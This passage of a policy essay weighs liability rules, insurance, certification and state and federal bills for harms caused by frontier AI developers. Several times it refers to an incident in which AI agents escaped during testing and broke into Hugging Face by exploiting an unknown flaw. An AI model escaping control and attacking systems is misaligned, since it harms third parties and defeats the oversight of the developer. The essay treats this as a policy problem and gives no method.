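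*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives away its model's weights collects little of the value that other people create with them, but it could owe damages for harm the model causes. Regulators have good evidence of how safe a vaccine is, because its maker tests it on thousands of people before release and doctors report side effects afterwards, but nobody has comparable evidence about the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

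Limits also make insurance easier to sell, because an insurer knows the most it could have to pay. This is one reason for the cap on nuclear liability. In the illustration, though, a cap of about $20 billion, which is low enough to insure commercially, is too low to make a strictly liable developer careful. The developer would buy the programme only if its insurer or a regulator insisted on it.

A third argument is that a developer might accept more outside scrutiny in return for protection from liability. Dean Ball developed this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under Ball's scheme, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, unless they had been reckless, deceitful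 or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of any private body that ignored violations.

Ball wants people with technical expertise to set standards that can change faster than legislation. The protection is also narrower than a general exemption. It would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because no customer misused the model. But a certified developer would have less reason to look for new ways to stop terrorists from using its model, since it would owe nothing as long as it met the existing standard.

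### Bills that offered protection

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have turned a similar idea into law. Private organisations approved by the state would have certified developers, giving them a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May. SB 53, which California enacted later, gives developers no protection from damages.

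Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. It would make a developer immune from lawsuits over an AI system's errors if the developer published enough about the system's design and limits and had not been reckless or dishonest. The professional would remain liable, which makes some sense when a doctor can check a model's diagnosis before acting on it. The same reasoning would not justify protecting the developer of a model that escapes during a test, because no professional could check the model's actions before they harmed anyone.

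Illinois considered a much broader exemption in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly). OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

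The bill sets no minimum standard for the protocol's safeguards. A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, and the models would not have to pass. OpenAI told *Wired* that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because the law does not usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness.

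The $1 billion threshold would also create a perverse incentive. If an agent attacked other companies' computers and the developer's monitoring stopped it after $900 million of damage, the developer could owe all $900 million. If the agent had continued until it had done $1.1 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing, provided it met the bill's conditions. The exemption is also available only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations or $100 million of computing, so it would protect the developers best able to compensate victims and leave smaller ones fully liable.

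The bill did not pass, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers. This undercuts the argument that a state can get developers audited only by offering them protection from lawsuits.

### The dispute with the Trump administration

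In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss safety. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee to be wary of any request for a liability exemption. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

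The antitrust waiver Amodei asked for would protect companies that cooperate from claims that they are running a cartel, but it would not reduce what the victims of a rogue agent could recover. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill in the spring was a clearer request for protection from damages.

Bessent nevertheless repeated the charge a week later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a television interview in which Bessent said that laboratories were warning of extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and that the administration would not provide one. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and said the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to".

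The refusal preserves the incentive only for developers that can pay, and it may not be credible for the largest disasters. Trout thinks developers get free protection from expecting a rescue. Such protection works like a liability cap.

Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish who must pay for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for preventing their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share that responsibility.

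The experts' doubts matter because a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay, not to what officials say it should pay. If a developer thinks a court would hold it liable for only one in five accidents, it will treat a $100 billion accident as if it would certainly have to pay $20 billion. At that level, the safety programme would save it $100 million under strict liability but cost $200 million. Uncertainty about existing law can therefore reduce a developer's care as much as a cap would.

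*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that in November the president's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. In October, the task force had threatened companies that failed to report them.

This guidance concerns penalties from regulators and leaves victims free to sue. Similarly, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Such protection is easier to defend than a cap on damages, because the regulator gives up a fine in exchange for information that could prevent the next accident. But it may not be enough to make developers candid, because a company that reports an incident may still be giving victims' lawyers the evidence they need.

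### Overriding state law

In 2025, House Republicans proposed a bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations* reports that the freeze exempted only state laws that imposed no substantive requirements on AI systems, and that it counted "civil liability" as such a requirement. Under the freeze, a state could not have enforced a strict liability law specific to AI developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

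In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ordinary negligence law would probably have survived because it applies to everyone. A state law imposing strict liability for accidents during training would have been more likely to be overridden, because a court might have treated it as regulating development.

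In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the draft, it has no three-year limit. But it preserves generally applicable laws, and liability for damages is not one of the three areas. A negligence claim like Hugging Face's could go ahead, and a state could probably still make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

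State insurance mandates could be more open to challenge. The section on audits covers requirements that developers get outside approval before training or releasing a model, or give outsiders access to it for an evaluation. A state could perhaps still require a developer to carry $2 billion of cover, but a court might strike down a requirement to let the insurer inspect its models. Those inspections would probably do more to reduce risk than any other part of the mandate. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Carson's group ARI, criticises the override of state safeguards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

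The FRONTIER Act would give broad immunity to the organisations that audit AI developers, but none to the developers themselves. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. If a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of the term from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and treatments.

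Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to audit a company that could cause $100 billion of harm. A small verifier could not pay damages on that scale, so the threat of such a lawsuit would add little to its care. But it could still lose its own assets and could buy some insurance, so liability would give it some incentive to be careful, and complete protection from property claims removes that incentive. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

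Anthropic has drafted a federal AI safety bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that outside evaluators would periodically assess developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. The government could block a model only if it risked $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. This threshold does not cap what victims can recover.

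A safety rule that does not limit damages can still help a developer in court, because American judges usually treat compliance as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. A favourable report from an evaluator could help in the same way.

### Can certification replace the threat of damages?

The same error rate does more harm in certification than in court, because a certifier decides before an accident and a court decides afterwards. Suppose a certificate gives complete protection from liability, and a certifier wrongly passes 30% of developers that have not adopted the $200 million programme. A developer can apply without the programme and buy it only if the application fails, which cuts its expected cost from $200 million to $140 million. If it can apply to three certifiers that make independent mistakes, it has a 66% chance of getting a certificate without the programme.

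Now suppose there is no safe harbour and a court fails to recognise the developer's carelessness 30% of the time. A developer that skips the programme still has a 70% chance of having to pay if an accident happens. It must decide how much care to take before it knows the verdict. If it has at least $100 billion, its expected liability is $700 million, so it buys the programme.

Auditors also have reasons to make mistakes in their customers' favour. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their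 readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that better rules can make auditors much more honest. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the industry, but developers would still choose their own verifiers. The experiment also depended on a chimney's emissions being easy to measure again. No instrument measures the chance of a model escaping, so a second verifier could not show that the first was wrong.

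Even an honest verifier might apply the wrong standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the $100 billion illustration, a release worth $3 billion passes that test without the safety programme, because its expected harm is $1 billion. But the programme would prevent $500 million of that harm at a cost of $200 million, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would fund it. The flaw in the standard would matter most if a later law made certification a defence, which the Act does not.

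King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensed verifiers can adapt as models and good practice change, unlike technical rules written into a statute. That is a good reason to use verifiers, but their judgments have no track record yet. The first evidence on compliance is discouraging. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes that California officials did not think the break-in at Hugging Face met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A developer could therefore have complied with the reporting requirement without telling the state about one of the most informative accidents so far.

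Certification is not a reliable enough sign of safety to replace liability for catastrophic harm. It might be enough for narrow, well-understood dangers. A tester can repeatedly check, for example, whether a model refuses a known set of questions about pathogens. But nobody knows which tests predict whether a model will behave safely once it has escaped its developer's control.

A legislature could still reward certification without making it a complete defence, by presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care but letting victims present evidence that it did not. Without the programme, a developer with at least $100 billion would face $1 billion in expected liability if victims always succeeded, so the programme would be worth buying if they succeeded more than one time in five. For a developer with $50 billion, victims would have to succeed more than two times in five. A developer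 with $10 billion would skip the programme even if victims always succeeded, and only a compulsory standard or an insurer could make it take part.

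## What liability misses even when developers can pay

A developer with unlimited money and no cap on its liability could pay for any accident, but a court would make it pay only for losses that the law recognises and that a victim can trace to it. In the $100 billion illustration, let *q* be the chance that an accident leads to a full award. The $200 million safety programme then saves a strictly liable developer *q* times $500 million on average, so the developer buys it only if *q* is above 40%.

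### Harm that nobody can trace

Suppose a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). For harm like this, *q* is close to zero.

How a developer releases a model affects how easily victims can trace harm to it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what each user does with it, but one that publishes the weights has no such record. Ramakrishnan argues that the need to prove causation therefore rewards publishing the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury might find that publishing the weights was careless. But a victim who cannot identify the model will struggle to get the case to a jury.

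Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation for victims who can't show which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken, so California's highest court let the women recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

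Dividing liability by market share would work poorly for AI, because some models are safer than others, whereas the DES pills were much the same whoever made them. If five developers of equal size shared liability for untraceable harm, one that bought the safety programme would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce its own expected liability by only $100 million. Victims would receive compensation, but no developer would have enough reason to buy the programme.

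### Losses the law leaves out

Other losses have an obvious cause but no legal remedy. If a model floods social media with false claims about an election, the whole country may be worse off, but no voter has an injury that a court would compensate. If an agent shuts down a payment network, the owner of the damaged computers can sue, but shops that lost a day's sales usually cannot. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it. The company may spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, but cannot recover the money under existing tort law.

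According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges also sometimes limit liability for very large accidents because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. If a strictly liable developer had to pay only $30 billion for a $100 billion accident, the safety programme would save the developer $150 million, which is less than the programme costs.

### Damage that appears years later

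A coding agent might write a flaw into the software that controls water treatment plants, and attackers might not find it for 20 years. A company that expects to earn 10% a year on its money values $100 billion in damages payable in 20 years at about $15 billion today, so the safety programme would save it only $74 million. If society discounts future losses at 3% a year, the programme is still worth $277 million to society and should go ahead.

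The managers who decide against the programme will probably have left before anyone sues. Some American states also bar product liability claims a set number of years after the sale, even if the defect has not hurt anyone by then.

### Pressure on rivals to move faster

Liability makes a developer pay for its own accidents, but that may not stop a race. Suppose two developers with unlimited money can each test a new model for another month or release it now. Skipping the tests adds $500 million of expected harm, which the developer would have to cover. A developer that releases first takes $1 billion of profit from the other, and customers gain nothing from having the model a month early. The table shows what one developer gains or loses.

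| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 0 | −$1 billion |
| **Developer releases now** | +$500 million | −$500 million |

The developer is $500 million better off releasing now, whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip the tests, and each ends up $500 million worse off than if both had tested. Liability fails here because the developer's $1 billion gain comes entirely at the rival's expense, so society gains nothing from it. A rule requiring both companies to test would leave both better off.

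Each laboratory can slow down whenever it wants, as Treasury Secretary Bessent remarked, but in this example a developer that did so alone would lose $1 billion. Weil accepts that races may be a separate problem from the harm developers impose on outsiders, and suggests addressing races through antitrust exemptions and international agreements.

There is some evidence that competition has cut testing short. Ramakrishnan cites lawsuits alleging that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early to beat Google by one day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

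An American testing rule would not bind foreign developers. Strict liability in the United States has a similar weakness, because developers might move to countries with weaker laws. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

### Safety research that helps everyone

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to find a training technique that halves the risk of a catastrophe for any developer that uses it. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the technique would save each of them $500 million in expected liability, or $2.5 billion in all. But ideas spread easily, and the developer that pays for the research would save only its own $500 million, so it wouldn't do the research.

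Strict liability still helps, because without it the technique would save none of them any money. With it, three of the developers could split the cost and each save money overall, though each would rather let the others pay. Negligence helps less, because a developer can avoid liability without doing any research, which Shavell lists among the things courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. Weil would use prizes and public funding to make up the shortfall.

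### Leaders who misjudge the risk or want to win

How much liability deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, the developers most eager to release may be those that most underestimate the danger.

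For example, suppose five developers are each considering a release worth $300 million, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. They estimate the chance at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 1.8%. The average of their estimates is correct, but the first developer expects to pay only $200 million in damages, so it releases its model. Society's expected loss from that release is $700 million.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes, could prevent this. If an insurer put the chance at 1%, it would charge at least $200 million for $20 billion of cover. The optimistic developer would also expect to pay $160 million for the uninsured harm. That makes $360 million in all, so it would not release the model.

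Insurance would do less to restrain a leader who accepts the insurer's estimate but values winning above money. Someone willing to give up $5 billion to be first would accept an expected bill of $1 billion. A regulator with the power to stop a release could block it however much that leader was willing to pay.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

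Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion at one developer and $200 billion at another, and the $200 million safety programme would halve a 1% risk at each. The programme would reduce expected harm by $50 million at the first and $1 billion at the second. A regulator that could not tell them apart would require both to buy it, although at the first it would cost $150 million more than the harm it prevented. Under strict liability, only the second would buy it, as long as *q* was above 20%.

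This factor favours liability for frontier AI, but less clearly than in Shavell's example of someone cutting down a tree beside a neighbour's garage. Developers know their models better than officials do, but they don't fully understand them. Regulators may know things a developer does not, such as what other laboratories have reported or which terrorist groups are looking for help with weapons. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation does better than liability if the regulator knows the danger is much greater than companies believe.

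A developer's inability to pay full damages is a reason to prefer regulation over liability for accidents that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take even larger risks, because a very profitable new model might save it and another accident would cost it little more.

A developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm, and it is a reason to prefer regulation for fraud, election interference and misuse of published weights. Liability is better suited to cases where an agent escapes from a test, because the developer's records may show what happened, as they did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

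Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more to administer for each dollar that victims receive. But these costs arise only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, so liability is usually cheaper to administer. Frontier AI is different because it has so few developers. An agency that spent $200 million a year inspecting five of them would spend $40 million per developer, which is small compared with the expected harm in the illustration. Inspecting every business that uses an AI agent would cost far more, so liability has a greater advantage for those businesses.

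Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is often best. In a numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm, depending on the injurer. The regulator knows how common each level of harm is, but not how much harm a particular injurer would cause. With regulation alone, it should require every injurer to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how adding liability changes that requirement.

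| Injurer's assets | Chance of being sued | Better tool if only one is available | Best required spending when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When liability works well, the regulator can set a lower minimum for spending on precautions, which spares the safest injurers from wasteful precautions. More dangerous injurers spend more than the minimum because they expect to pay for accidents. In the last row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to make anyone spend more than the minimum.

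For AI, this suggests combining minimum rules with liability where victims can trace the harm, and relying mainly on rules where they cannot.

### Whether liability should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and to support regulation after that. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies to cover what it misses.

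Their positions overlap considerably. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference, and that governments may have to regulate open models directly. Weil also doubts that a developer could keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much it expected to pay in damages, and suggests security rules and government help.

Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues differ over how much regulators can usefully do. Weil expects agencies that understand AI less well than its developers to make some rules too strict and others too lax. If a precaution is clearly worthwhile, Weil thinks a developer that expects to pay for accidents will probably take it without a rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think developers know more than regulators, but they don't trust every developer to judge its own risks well, so they want all developers to have to take minimum precautions.

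The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. OpenAI had a warning in May that no outside agency had, but the warning did not reach the people leading the July response. A rule requiring developers to investigate every escape might have helped. But California officials did not think the incident met their state's reporting threshold, which shows that a rule can miss an important accident.

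Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether liability would help developers discover risks. Weil argues that strict liability rewards developers for finding new safety measures, while Ramakrishnan expects lawsuits to discourage them from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mainly from toxic products, whose makers had reasons not to test them. Strict liability would not fully remove the incentive to avoid testing, because evidence that a company knew of a danger can still help victims prove causation or win punitive damages.

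There is little evidence about AI developers themselves. OpenAI published a detailed account of the break-in despite the risk of being sued, which counts somewhat against Ramakrishnan's worry. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

Another disagreement is about speed. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort cases can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle before a judgment can create new law. *Garcia*, the chatbot case in Florida, settled before the court decided whether the app was defective. Weil answers that legislatures can set liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the damages they expect. That would work, but Weil's plan would then need new laws as much as regulation does. Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, while the main liability bills in Congress are still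 proposals.

Weil's best argument is that nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so no set of rules short of a ban on more powerful models could guarantee safety. But a rule can be worth having without guaranteeing safety, as the testing rule in the race example is, because it prevents $500 million of expected harm at each developer. Weil's argument is a better reason to keep liability alongside regulation than to do without regulation, because a developer that follows every rule may still impose a large risk on other people.

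In September 2024, a few months after the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought such capabilities were emerging and regulation was urgent. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, supports that change of mind.

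### How state safety laws can help victims

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

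The fines are small for such large companies. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, and New York has the same cap for a first violation. The laws could have a greater effect through lawsuits. Suppose a developer's published framework promises the $200 million safety programme and the developer skips it. If the broken promise raises the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 50%, it adds $200 million to the developer's expected liability for a $100 billion accident.

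One developer's framework can also help people harmed by another developer, by showing what precautions are practical. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can influence courts, because judges consider what is reasonable, not only what is common. However, if courts hold developers to their published promises, developers have a reason to keep those promises vague. Legislators could counter this by specifying what a framework must contain.

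Developers have a reason to hide incidents, because a report can show that they knew about a danger before a later accident. Suppose an incident caused $1 billion of harm, and hiding it would cut the developer's chance of paying from 80% to 40%. The expected saving would be $400 million, far more than a $1 million fine for hiding it.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose harm they have caused. With triple damages for concealed incidents, the developer would expect to pay $1.2 billion if it hid the incident and $800 million if it reported it.

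Audits could supply expert evidence that victims would struggle to get otherwise. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to test models. Such experts may be reluctant to testify against a developer. An audit report written before an accident would give victims an expert assessment without their having to find a willing witness, if the auditor was independent and a court could order the developer to hand over the report.

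Liability covers accidents that legislators did not foresee or chose to leave out. Even if the Hugging Face incident fell below California's reporting threshold, the company could bring a negligence claim. Courts can also respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency to write a rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a developer may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single regulator.

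### Should following the rules be a defence?

A legislature could make compliance with safety regulations a complete defence instead of just evidence of reasonable care. That would make liability more predictable, avoid punishing developers for following the government's instructions, and protect useful services from mistaken verdicts.

But as with Ball's proposed certification, developers would have less reason to do more than the rules required. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that safety practices would stop improving while people still know little about how to make AI safe.

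Shavell's numerical example shows why a regulator would also have to change the standard. The $70 minimum is enough in the first row only because liability makes the more dangerous injurers spend more. If compliance excused everyone from liability, the regulator would have to raise the minimum to $86.12. The safest injurers would then have to overspend, and the most dangerous would still spend too little.

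Treating compliance as a complete defence would be especially hard to justify under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. A developer could comply by publishing an accurate account of weak safeguards, which would show honesty but be little evidence of reasonable care. A favourable audit under the Illinois law could deserve more weight if the auditor had tested the safeguards that later failed than if it had only checked that the developer followed its own plan.

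A developer has a stronger claim to protection from liability when its model has passed a required test for a well-understood danger, such as helping people make a known pathogen. A court could reasonably presume that the developer took due care over that danger, but not over the risk of an agent escaping and attacking another company.
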